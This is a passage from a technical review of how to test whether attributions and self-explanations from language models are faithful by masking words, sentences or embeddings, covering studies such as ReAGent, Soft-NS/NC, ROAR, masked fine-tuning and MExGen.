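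They also trained some classifiers on masked examples, to make masked inputs familiar. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, explanations found by random search then scored 32 points on comprehensiveness, compared with 56 for ordinary classifiers. The retrained classifiers are different models, so some of that gap may reflect what they learned. Even so, the gap suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores considerably.

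*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example in which masking fails in the other direction. A classifier labels a snippet of a film review as positive, and an attribution method ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. The researchers replace the words one by one with a marker for an unknown word, shown here as □.

| Input | Probability of "positive" |
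|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The □ images and solemn words | 97.6% |
| The □ □ and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The □ □ and □ words | 71.7% |
| □ □ □ and □ words | 86.0% |
| □ □ □ □ □ words | 94.8% |

The label never changes, and the classifier becomes more confident again as the last clues disappear. A test that masks words until the label changes would give this explanation the worst possible score. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, masking never changed RoBERTa's prediction for 86% of comments, compared with 9% for BERT, though the two classifiers were about equally accurate. Around 91% of the comments were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. A classifier is therefore right to keep its prediction, but the test lowers its score for doing so.

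These results come from small classifiers. Modern language models are trained on many typos, fragments and redacted documents, so a gap in the prompt probably disrupts them less. The greater risk may be that a model responds sensibly to the masked prompt, which differs from the one the explanation was about.

### When the mask changes the question

Suppose a model answers the closed-book question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", and an explanation highlights "capital". The tester deletes that word, leaving the ungrammatical "What is the of France?" The model might read this as "What is France?" and describe a country in western Europe. The explanation gets an excellent score because the answer has changed completely, but the model has answered a different question. The tester has learned only that "capital" helped to specify the request, which was clear without running the model.

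Deleting "France" has a similar effect. The model may ask which country the user means, or explain what capital is in economics. Almost any explanation that names a content word would do well on this test, even if it had nothing to do with how the model found the answer. Testing sufficiency is no more helpful, because the model would probably still answer "Paris" if given only "capital France".

A word in a prompt can either specify the task or supply evidence for the answer. In the film review, "superb" is evidence, and the tester can delete it without removing the request to judge the sentiment. In the question about France, every word specifies the task. The evidence that Paris is the capital is in the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, so masking the prompt cannot remove it.

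Researchers have usually avoided this problem by leaving the question intact. Hase and colleagues used six datasets, four of which pair a query with a document. In those four, they never replaced words in the query because it determines how the model should process the document. This rule is sensible, but it would leave nothing to mask in a closed-book question, which has no document.

Masking a word in an open-ended request has the same weakness. If the tester deletes "sad" from "Write a sad story about a lighthouse keeper", the new story may well be cheerful. That shows that the model follows instructions, but not why the original story had a storm in it or why the keeper had a daughter.

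### Answers that survive the mask

Suppose the tester masks "cracked cables" in the passage but leaves the question about the bridge intact. The model could still guess structural damage from the question alone, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model had relied on the highlighted words.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of the predictions made by Mistral and Llama 2, two small open models. The tests used e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against evidence.

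Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to the models' heavy bias towards particular labels. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 labelled the second sentence as following from the first in more than 80% of cases. A model with a default answer can give it without using the input or knowing any of the facts. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the study when they argue that models rely on internal knowledge, but although the experiment shows that an answer can stay the same after masking, it is poor evidence that memory is the reason.

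Further training on each task reduced the bias. Masking the whole input then changed 57% to 81% of predictions on e-SNLI, but still only 19% to 30% on FEVER. FEVER has two labels, so if a model predicts one of them for every fully masked input, masking can't change the predictions that already had that label. A tester therefore needs to know how the model responds to a fully masked input before interpreting its response to a partly masked one.

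Fayyaz and colleagues also tested masking random words for comparison. On e-SNLI, after the extra training, masking the words that Mistral named changed 16% of its predictions, masking random words changed 27%, and masking words chosen by a gradient method changed 50%. The model's own explanations look worse than chance, but the comparison may be slightly unfair to them because models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the input, which would have left less to mask.

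### Refusals and repairs

A chat model may also decline to answer a prompt with missing words. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 film-review sentences, state its confidence and score the importance of each word. When they removed words from a sentence, the model sometimes refused to label it, so they told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense.

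In a free-text task, a refusal, such as a reply that the bridge passage seems incomplete, would differ from the original answer about as much as any text could, whichever words the tester removed. An explanation would then get credit for naming words whose removal leaves an obvious gap. Telling the model to guess prevents this, but it also encourages the default answers and fallbacks that make the removed words seem unimportant.

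With the instruction in place, Huang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because removing words often had no effect. Removing a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words when it scored the words before giving its verdict, and for 54.5% when it gave the verdict first. The researchers suggest that the model inferred the missing words or treated the gaps as typing errors. In one example, it was 90% confident that "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" was positive. With only "One of the , movies ." left, it was still 80% confident, perhaps because "one of the … movies" often continues with praise. Its confidence fell to 50% when the researchers removed "One".

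ChatGPT also tended to give its confidence in round numbers, which hid small effects and left the test with little power to separate good explanations from bad ones. When the model explained first, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for its own word scores, 0.17 for LIME and 0.15 for deleting one word at a time, yet the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Perhaps all three were mediocre and a much better explanation existed, or the test may have been too coarse to tell them apart.

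### Repeated evidence

Sentences can duplicate each other's information, as "doctor" and "patient" did in the XPrompt example. If a longer report on the bridge gives the cause twice, deleting either sentence changes nothing. An answer can also depend on two facts together. Suppose the city closes any bridge with a safety rating below 3, and the Mill Street bridge scored 2. If the report gives these facts in separate sentences, deleting either one removes the support for the answer.

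In the table, support for the original answer is 1 if the remaining sentences establish that answer and 0 otherwise.

| Sentences left in the passage | Cause stated twice | Both facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Deleting both sentences causes a loss of 1 whether the report repeats the cause or the answer needs both facts. But the losses from deleting each sentence separately add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If the sentences contributed independently, as the linearity assumption requires, the separate losses would add up to the joint loss. Deleting a set of words at once, as comprehensiveness does, helps if the explanation lists every copy of the evidence. An explanation that lists only one copy will still fail, even if that was the copy the model used.

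Experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that masking can distort comparisons between models. On a task of identifying a medical worker's occupation from a short biography, they masked the words that people had marked as important. This changed 44% of Mistral's predictions before extra training and 14% afterwards, although masking the entire biography still changed 85%. They suggest that the trained model had learned to use more of the clues in each biography, so it could often make the same prediction without the masked ones. The usual reading would be that the same human explanations had become much less faithful, but the model may only have become better at the task.

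### Which tasks each failure affects

How much these failures matter depends on what the prompt contains. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of task, based on the arguments and experiments above.

| Failure | Closed-book question | Summary or answer from a document | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Serious, because the prompt is short | Mild for a small deletion, worse as more text disappears | Serious for short prompts |
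| Changed request | Almost unavoidable | Avoidable if the tester leaves the question alone | Almost unavoidable |
| Answer from memory | Always present, because memory holds the evidence | Common when the document agrees with general knowledge | Always present, because most of the content comes from training |
| Refusal or request for clarification | Likely if a key word is missing | Possible if the gap is obvious | Less likely, because the model can still write something |
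| Repeated evidence | Rare | Common, especially with several documents | Occasional, when one word implies another |

Masking makes most sense when the answer comes from a document, because the tester can remove evidence and keep the question. Results from Crothers and colleagues support the view that masking disrupts short texts more than long ones. Masking two tokens in film reviews that averaged 12 tokens moved the model's internal representation far from those of ordinary reviews, while the same amount of masking had only a minor effect in comments that averaged 97 tokens.

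### A check that allows "unknown"

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used the refusals that had been a problem for Huang and colleagues. They reasoned that if an explanation lists all the words a model needs, the model should be unable to answer without them, so they gave the model a way to report that it could not answer.

Their self-consistency check begins by asking the model to classify a text. For a film review, the permitted answers are "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown", and the prompt warns that some words may be missing. The tester then asks for one of three explanations:

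- For a feature attribution, the model lists the most important words, and the tester replaces them in the text with "[REDACTED]".
- For a redaction, the model rewrites the text itself and puts "[REDACTED]" in place of the important words.
- For a counterfactual, the model edits the text, with as few changes as possible, so that the label becomes the opposite.

Finally, the model classifies the edited text in a fresh session, since in the same conversation it might give the opposite label only because the user had just asked for it. A feature attribution or redaction passes if the model can no longer classify the text, and a counterfactual passes if the model gives the requested label. The faithfulness score is the share of explanations that pass.

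Madsen and colleagues tried this on four datasets. IMDB consists of film reviews. bAbI-1 has simple artificial stories with questions about where someone is, and MCTest has longer stories with multiple-choice questions. In RTE, the task is to decide whether one text implies another. They tested Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion.

No type of explanation was consistently faithful across models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, feature attributions for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The larger Llama 2's counterfactuals were faithful only on film reviews, and its feature attributions only on RTE and bAbI-1. Rewording the prompts made little difference, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the variation. These models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence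 about current ones. The finding that faithfulness depends on the task and type of explanation is more likely to still hold, but it also needs retesting.

The criterion for passing is also fairly easy to exploit. In one published example, Llama 2 was given a short, hostile review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly and told to make it positive with as few edits as possible. It wrote an almost entirely new review that praised the film, and the check counted this as faithful because the new label was positive. But such an extensive rewrite shows very little about which words made the original negative. A model could likewise pass the redaction test by blanking out everything, although Madsen and colleagues did not observe this.

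They scored only texts that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that had mistaken a positive review for a negative one might be asked to make it negative, and could pass without changing a word. Fayyaz and colleagues object that this restriction can discard more than half of a dataset. It also conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice that a test should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A simple fix is to ask for the opposite of the label the model gave.

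### Does the marker solve the out-of-distribution problem?

Madsen and colleagues used a visible marker instead of deleting words, which can leave ungrammatical text. They also addressed the worry about unfamiliar inputs more directly, by comparing two tests. In the redaction test, the model writes the masked text itself, so they consider that text in-distribution. In the feature attribution test, a program inserts the markers. The two tests gave similar results, so they concluded that masking had not caused problems in the feature attribution test either.

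The reply is weaker than it looks because the model writes "[REDACTED]" on the prompt's instructions, so the result need not resemble ordinary text. Both tests also give the model a text full of markers and ask whether it can still be classified. If the markers push the model towards "unknown", they would do so in both tests, so similar scores would not rule out this effect. The scores were also not always similar, since Falcon 40B did much better than other models at redaction on IMDB and MCTest.

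Madsen and colleagues also found that mentioning redaction in the prompt hardly affected accuracy on complete texts. This shows that the instruction is harmless, but not how the redaction markers affect the model's answers. A stronger control would be to redact the same number of random words. If the model still gave its original label after random redactions but answered "unknown" when the named words were redacted, unfamiliarity with redacted text would be a poor explanation of the difference.

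### What later studies added

Several researchers have used or adapted this kind of check. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, found that the words the models picked out agreed well with human judgement but did not always describe the decision fully. Counterfactuals could be highly faithful, but each one needed checking.

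In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested whether training could raise the scores. They masked each word of a text in turn, found the word whose masking most reduced the model's confidence, and trained the model to name it. Masking the single word that a 7-billion-parameter model named changed its prediction for 12% of tweets before training and 30% after. Scores also rose in most of the other settings, and training on one style of explanation often improved the others.

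Since the researchers used masking both to choose the training answers and to mark the results, the gain shows that models can learn to predict the effects of a mask. Anything misleading about masking therefore also affects this result. Masking even the words that the researchers had chosen for their influence changed the prediction for only 34% of tweets. For most tweets, probably no single word could have passed the test, so a score of 12% is less damning than it first appears.

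In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and e-SNLI. They asked each model to edit the text to get the opposite of its own prediction, so they did not need to discard examples the model had misclassified. The share of counterfactuals that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When asked to identify the key evidence before editing, models made smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people had marked, but these edits changed the label less reliably. The instruction therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful by this measure.

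The effect of size is large, but it may not mean that bigger models know more about themselves. A bigger model is better at writing a clearly positive review, which almost any competent classifier would label positive. Madsen and colleagues had already allowed for the possibility that a model could imitate people well enough, both when it classifies and when it edits, for its explanations to be consistent with its behaviour without any access to its own workings. They were content to call such explanations faithful, but anyone who wants to know what led the model to its original answer probably needs more than this consistency.

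### Why the check needs a closed answer set

All of these checks depend on knowing in advance which answers count as a change. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) measures the difference in probability between the correct answer's token and the alternative's, so it needs exactly two candidates. The check by Madsen and colleagues needs an opposite label for counterfactuals and a recognisable "unknown" for the other explanations.

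A question about a document can meet part of this requirement. If the model replies that the masked bridge passage gives no reason for the closure, that reply means "unknown". But a vaguer reply about the inspection would be neither the original answer nor "unknown", and a summary could lose one of its ten claims and keep the rest. A story has no opposite, and a request for a story contains nothing that the model could report as unknown. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on classification limits how far their results apply to open-ended writing.

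Prose explanations are even harder to test, because the tester doesn't know what to redact. Madsen and colleagues told the models not to explain their answers further, and they removed any reasons a model gave anyway, because the check couldn't validate them. They saw "no reason to trust more free-form explanations" where such a check is impossible. In the bridge example, one such explanation would be "I relied on the inspection report, not on the mayor."

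## Gentler masking and models trained to accept it

If an explanation scores individual words, the tester at least knows which words to mask. Some researchers have changed the mask so that the prompt loses information without becoming nonsense. Others have trained the model on masked text so that prompts with gaps resemble its training data.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, built an attribution method that replaces words with plausible alternatives. ReAGent explains one generated token at a time. It gives every earlier token a random score and then repeats four steps:

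1. Choose 30% of the earlier tokens at random.
2. Replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts for those positions.
3. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls.
4. If it falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others. If it rises, do the opposite.

The loop stops when ReAGent can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and the target is still among the model's three most probable next tokens. The method uses only the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

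In one example, the narrator arrives in Tennessee, an unrelated sentence about a phone call follows, and the narrator is then staying in "my favorite city". GPT-2 continued the text with "Nashville". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city". Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one, also identified "Tennessee" but gave some weight to the phone call.

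Plausible replacements can still give misleading results. In the bridge passage, RoBERTa might replace "cracked" with "damaged", which keeps most of the evidence and makes "cracked" look unimportant. It might instead choose "new", and the answer could then change because of what "new" implies.

Natural replacements also show little sign of giving better explanations. When Zhao and Shan used random words from the vocabulary instead, ReAGent's explanations did better on their comprehensiveness score for all six models compared, though the sufficiency scores were mixed. Random words needed roughly 9 to 35 times as many updates, so the main benefit of natural replacements may be speed.

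### Blanking words according to their scores

To evaluate ReAGent, Zhao and Shan adapted two scores that Zhao and Aletras had proposed for classifiers in 2023. Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Both treat every attribution score as a probability, instead of using a cut-off such as the top 10% of words, as the usual tests do.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $s_i$ its attribution score, between 0 and 1. For sufficiency, the tester computes

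$$x'_i = e_i x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

so $e_i$ is 1 with probability $s_i$ and 0 otherwise. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding in about nine runs out of ten, and in the other run the embedding becomes all zeros. For comprehensiveness, the tester uses $1 - s_i$, which mostly blanks the important words.

The tester then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Tracking only the chosen token worked badly, because its probability often fell almost to zero. Zhao and Shan therefore used the Hellinger distance between the two whole distributions, $P$ and $P'$:

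$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Write $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for the distance when the tester mostly keeps the important words, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ for the distance when the tester mostly blanks them, and $\Delta_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

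$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

If the three distances are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, Soft-NS is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and Soft-NC is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Higher is better for both, unlike ERASER's sufficiency gap, for which lower is better.

For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan scored every fifth token and averaged the results. This reduces computation, but it can skip the words that matter. Suppose each word and the full stop in "The city closed the bridge because an inspection found cracked cables." are separate tokens. If scoring starts at "city", it covers only "city", "an" and the full stop, and misses the cause of the closure.

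ReAGent was the only method that consistently beat random scores. Its lead was large when the model had to produce one specific word, as in the Tennessee example. Soft-NC, expressed as the logarithm of its ratio to the result for random scores, averaged 5.40 across the six models for ReAGent and 1.87 for the runner-up. When the models continued biographies, the lead almost disappeared (1.98 against 1.91).

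### Why generous scores win

Soft scores have a flaw that Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, traced to the average attribution score. If a text has $m$ tokens, the expected share that the sufficiency test keeps is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

Take two explanations of the same four-word input:

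| Explanation | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Expected share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.405 |

Every score in B is the square of the score in A, so both rank the words identically. But A keeps about 50% more words than B, so it will usually get a better Soft-NS simply because the model receives more of the input. A also has an advantage on Soft-NC, where it blanks 60% of the words and B blanks 40.5%.

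The effect is large in practice. On film reviews with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each token's contribution inside the network, kept 8 words, with a Soft-NS of 0.032. Random scores beat all six established methods tested. This may help explain why so many methods did no better than random in Zhao and Shan's results, and it makes ReAGent's lead hard to interpret.

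Huang and Chan correct for this by choosing a target share $\pi$ and raising each explanation's scores to whatever power $\alpha$ gives that share:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For a target of 0.60, A needs no change and B needs a power of 0.5, which turns B's scores into A's. For a target of 0.405, A needs a power of 2. The two explanations therefore get the same result at every target. Huang and Chan call the corrected scores π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. They compute these scores for shares from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

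The spacing of the scores still matters. The scores 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55 also average 0.60 and rank the words in the same order as A, but they keep the first word only slightly more often than the last. The correction has no effect on a plain highlight, which scores every word 0 or 1, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged.

### Results on open generation

Huang and Chan tested the corrected scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification tasks and two open generation tasks. The generation tasks were TellMeWhy, where the model explains why a character in a short story did something, and WikiBio, where it continues a biography.

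On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on both open tasks, for both models. Comprehensiveness was less reassuring. These are some of the results for one of the two models on biographies:

| Method | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.573 | 0.481 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.570 | 0.482 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.456 | 0.765 |
| Random scores | 0.412 | 0.615 |

Saliency and Input × Gradient, two simple gradient methods, had the best sufficiency but the worst comprehensiveness. Value Zeroing had the best comprehensiveness and, apart from random scores, the worst sufficiency. A gradient method might find a few words that are enough for the prediction but miss others that carry the same information. That would explain a modest comprehensiveness score, but these methods scored well below random. Perhaps blanking scattered words disturbs the model for reasons unrelated to the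 evidence those words carry.

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. However, they set the number of network layers it used to whatever scored best for each dataset and model. For one model, attention, Value Zeroing and another gradient method would all have had higher averages than Grad-ELLM without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

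ReAGent had the lowest average sufficiency apart from random scores. This result is inconclusive because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 updates to save time, whereas it had averaged more than 100 on every model in the earlier experiments.

The methods generally beat random scores only when the model kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needed that much context or whether the methods had put the most important words in the wrong order.

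### Fixed or recomputed attention

When a tester blanks "cracked cables", the model recomputes its attention weights and may draw more heavily on "inspection report". The result then reflects both the loss of the words and the change in attention. Huang and Chan also ran a version that stores the attention weights from the original prompt and reuses them after blanking, so any change in the output comes mainly from losing the content of the blanked words.

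With fixed attention, Saliency and Input × Gradient beat random scores on comprehensiveness for both models' biographies. Their failure in the table therefore seems to depend on how that model redistributed its attention.

Fixed attention better tests what produced the original output, because the model is less able to compensate for the missing words. But it requires access to the network's internals, and it puts the network in a state that it would never reach by itself, with attention weights from one prompt and content from another. Recomputed attention shows what the model would do with the blanked prompt, which may differ from what it did with the original.

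### Are blank embeddings more natural than deleted words?

Soft masking is probably no gentler than ordinary masking, because "soft" describes only how the test chooses words to blank. In Huang and Chan's formula, each run either keeps a word or blanks it completely, so it is an ordinary masking test with randomly chosen words. Zhao and Shan's version multiplies each embedding by a list of random zeros and ones, which can leave part of the embedding in place. No real token has an embedding that is all zeros or partly zeroed at random, whereas a person might type a sentence with a missing word.

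The BoolQ results are another reason to doubt that high Soft-NC values show the explanations found the right words. Soft-NC should stay below 1 if blanking the whole prompt disturbs the model most. For one model, every method's π-Soft-NC was between 1.56 and 2.40, and random scores got 1.89, so partly blanked prompts moved the predictions much further than a completely blank one. This may be because the model's default answer to a blank prompt resembled its original answer, or because the scattered blanks confused it.

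Huang and Chan acknowledge that blanked inputs may still differ from natural text. They suggest combining their correction with changes that respect the meaning of the prompt.

### Retraining on masked text

If no mask is natural to an existing model, a tester can train a new model on masked text. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a method from 2019, does this. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) describes the method and its faults. The tester uses an explanation method to rank the words in every example by importance, masks the highest-ranked ones and trains a new classifier on the result. If accuracy falls further than it does after random masking, the explanation method has found important words.

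Repeated evidence is a problem here too, because the new classifier can learn from any copy that the tester leaves unmasked. Recursive ROAR therefore masks a few words, retrains, ranks the remaining words again and masks more. This requires training many classifiers.

The masks can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation method tends to pick adjectives in positive reviews and "not" in negative ones, a classifier can learn to predict the label from the positions of the masks. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar fault in systems that train an explainer and a classifier together, where the explainer learns to encode the prediction in its choice of words.

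Masked fine-tuning, the alternative from the 2024 paper, uses random masks, which carry no such signal. The developer trains the classifier once, leaving half of each training batch as ordinary text. In the other half, the developer masks a random share of each example, from none to all of it. Madsen and colleagues call the result a faithfulness measurable model, because a tester can mask any set of words without retraining.

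They tried this with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall, although training took about twice as long. When every word was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the new ones matched that baseline. The researchers also compared the network's internal values on masked test examples with those on masked validation examples. This check repeatedly flagged masked text as out-of-distribution for ordinary classifiers, but rarely did so for the new ones. That result is encouraging, though a statistical test like this can't prove that an input is in-distribution.

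To score an explanation method, the tester masks the top 10% of words, ranks the rest again, masks another 10%, and so on. The score is the average gap in accuracy between this procedure and random masking. On short film reviews, the score was 56 percentage points for a search for the most damaging order of masks, 52 for masking one word at a time, and 32 for Integrated Gradients. One version of Input × Gradient scored −4, which is worse than random masking.

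The two leading methods choose words by masking them, so they should do well on a masking test, though this advantage matters less once the model has learned to handle masks. The words are also ranked again after each round, so the test evaluates a series of explanations, while a user would normally see only the first.

### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, researchers at the company Guide Labs extended this idea from classifiers to a language model that writes text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement means that the attribution predicts what will happen when someone intervenes on the model, for example by masking a word. Let $\ell_y$ be the model's raw score for output token $y$. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in that score and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change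 that the attribution predicts, agreement requires

$$\left|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y\right| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance chosen by the tester. Validity means that the model's training included interventions of that kind.

Suppose an attribution implies that masking "cracked" in the bridge passage will lower the score of "cracked" in the answer by 2.0, and the score actually falls by 1.7. The attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1. This test is stricter than comprehensiveness, which rewards a large effect whether or not the explanation predicted its size.

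The result still depends on which interventions the tester tries. If the passage states the cause twice, an attribution that gives both copies a score of zero may correctly predict the effect of masking either one alone. Its prediction fails only when the tester masks both.

Most language models don't meet the validity condition because they learn to predict the next token from unmasked text. Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs, instead learns to restore randomly masked tokens. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the position where it is most confident. When the developers trained the model to follow instructions, they kept masking user prompts as well as answers so that masked prompts would stay familiar.

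Steerling-8B's input attributions use Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the starting point. For an input token with embedding $T$, the method moves from the mask's embedding $T_{\text{mask}}$ to $T$ in $S$ small steps and averages the model's sensitivity along the way:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\left(T - T_{\text{mask}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{T^{(k)}}\, \ell_y, \qquad T^{(k)} = T_{\text{mask}} + \frac{k}{S}\left(T - T_{\text{mask}}\right)$$

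Madsen and colleagues say that this path stays within the model's training distribution. That seems true of its two ends, but the points in between are blends of masked and present tokens, and in training a token is always either masked or present.

Integrated Gradients scores need not match the effect of masking one word. In its usual form, the method moves all the words away from the mask together, so the scores add up to the effect of masking the whole prompt. The four interpretability metrics in the Guide Labs paper concern a different kind of attribution, which divides each output score among human-readable concepts inside the network. That division is exact by design, but it doesn't show how accurately the word scores predict the effect of a mask.

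Familiar masks also leave some of the earlier problems unsolved. A model trained to restore missing words should be very good at guessing that "capital" is missing from "What is the ___ of France?" It may therefore still answer "Paris", which would make "capital" look unimportant.

### What long answers would require

Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, computes a separate set of scores for every output token it explains. It averaged about 240 updates per run on the smaller GPT-2 models, and Zhao and Shan averaged the scores from three runs. At that rate, scoring every fifth token of a 400-token answer would take nearly 60,000 updates, each of which would run the model at least once.

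Earlier parts of the answer are also hard to handle. Zhao and Shan treat them as part of the input, so the test can blank them too, but then much of the credit may go to the answer's own words instead of the document. Huang and Chan blank only the prompt in their formulas, so prefix leakage remains a problem.

Madsen and colleagues suggest that masked fine-tuning needs only a different performance measure, such as ROUGE or BLEU, to work on long outputs. This seems too optimistic, since both measure word overlap and handle paraphrases badly. Both also need a reference answer, and an open-ended request has no single correct one. The tester could use the model's original answer as the reference, but would still need to compare claims rather than words and include a resampling baseline.

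It is also unclear what a model should learn to write when most of its document is masked. A classifier can learn to fall back on the most common label, but a model trained to reproduce the full summary from a masked document learns to invent the missing facts. Training it to say that information is missing seems better, though the developer must then decide, for every random mask, which claims the remaining text still supports.

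The agreement condition applies to the score of one output token. Steerling-8B can combine attributions for a group of tokens, but a sum of token scores may not show whether the answer would make the same claims after masking. Leakage can also run in both directions, because within each block the model uses words on both sides of a gap. A better test would be to predict which claims will remain after masking, have the model write a new answer, and check the prediction against it.

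### Which model the result describes

In 2021, Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to accept missing words so that they could search for the smallest set of words that still produced a given token. Zhao and Shan's more basic objection to retraining was that the result might describe the retrained model and not the original.

This objection seems decisive against ROAR, which trains its classifiers only for the test. It is weaker against masked fine-tuning, because the developer can deploy the model that was trained on masks, and the tester then measures the model that people use. The result is still little evidence about an earlier version, even if both are equally accurate. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave contradictory explanations of the same input.

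On a question-answering task built from short artificial stories, the two kinds of retraining also gave Integrated Gradients different scores, 98% of the theoretical maximum with masked fine-tuning and 42% with Recursive ROAR. Part of the gap may come from label leakage and other faults in ROAR rather than from differences between the models. But training on masks could plausibly change which words a model relies on, by rewarding it for finding other clues when the obvious ones are missing.

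Neither approach can be used to test an explanation from an existing commercial model without the developer's help. Switching to Steerling-8B would currently mean accepting a weaker model. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B, which was trained with far more computing power. A developer could instead include masked prompts when training its main model. The classifier results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy, but they come from a much smaller model that chose labels rather than writing paragraphs.

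## Removing whole sentences and documents from the context

Few testers can retrain a model to accept masked input. But in context-grounded generation, where a model writes a summary or answer from documents in the prompt, anyone can delete a whole sentence and leave the document readable. A thirty-sentence news article still looks like a news article with one sentence removed, though a pronoun such as "It" may no longer refer to anything.

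### From sentences down to words

MExGen, the method for which Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared measures of text change, explains an answer in four steps:

1. Split the context into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words, using a grammar parser to find the boundaries.
2. Choose a measure that turns the output into a number, such as the average log-probability of the original answer or its BERTScore similarity to a new one.
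3. Remove parts of the context and estimate how much each one influenced that number.
4. Split the most influential parts into smaller ones and repeat the third step.

The simplest estimate is leave-one-out. If $S(x)$ is the output measure for the full context and $S(x_{\setminus s})$ is the measure without part $s$, the influence of $s$ is

$$\xi_s = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus s})$$

C-LIME, a variant of LIME, removes up to two or three parts at once. It fits a weight to each part so that the weights of the parts still present add up to roughly the observed score. It uses about five to ten runs per part, whereas LIME often uses thousands in total. L-SHAP averages the effect of removing a part over cases where its neighbours are present and cases where one or two of them are also missing.

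The fourth step saves a lot of computation. Suppose an article has 30 sentences of 20 words each. Removing each word in turn would take 600 runs. Removing each sentence takes 30 runs. If the tester then splits only the top sentence into words, those 20 words and the other 29 sentences take another 49 runs, for a total of 79. The drawback is that when an article states a fact twice, MExGen may give neither sentence a high score and so never split them into words.

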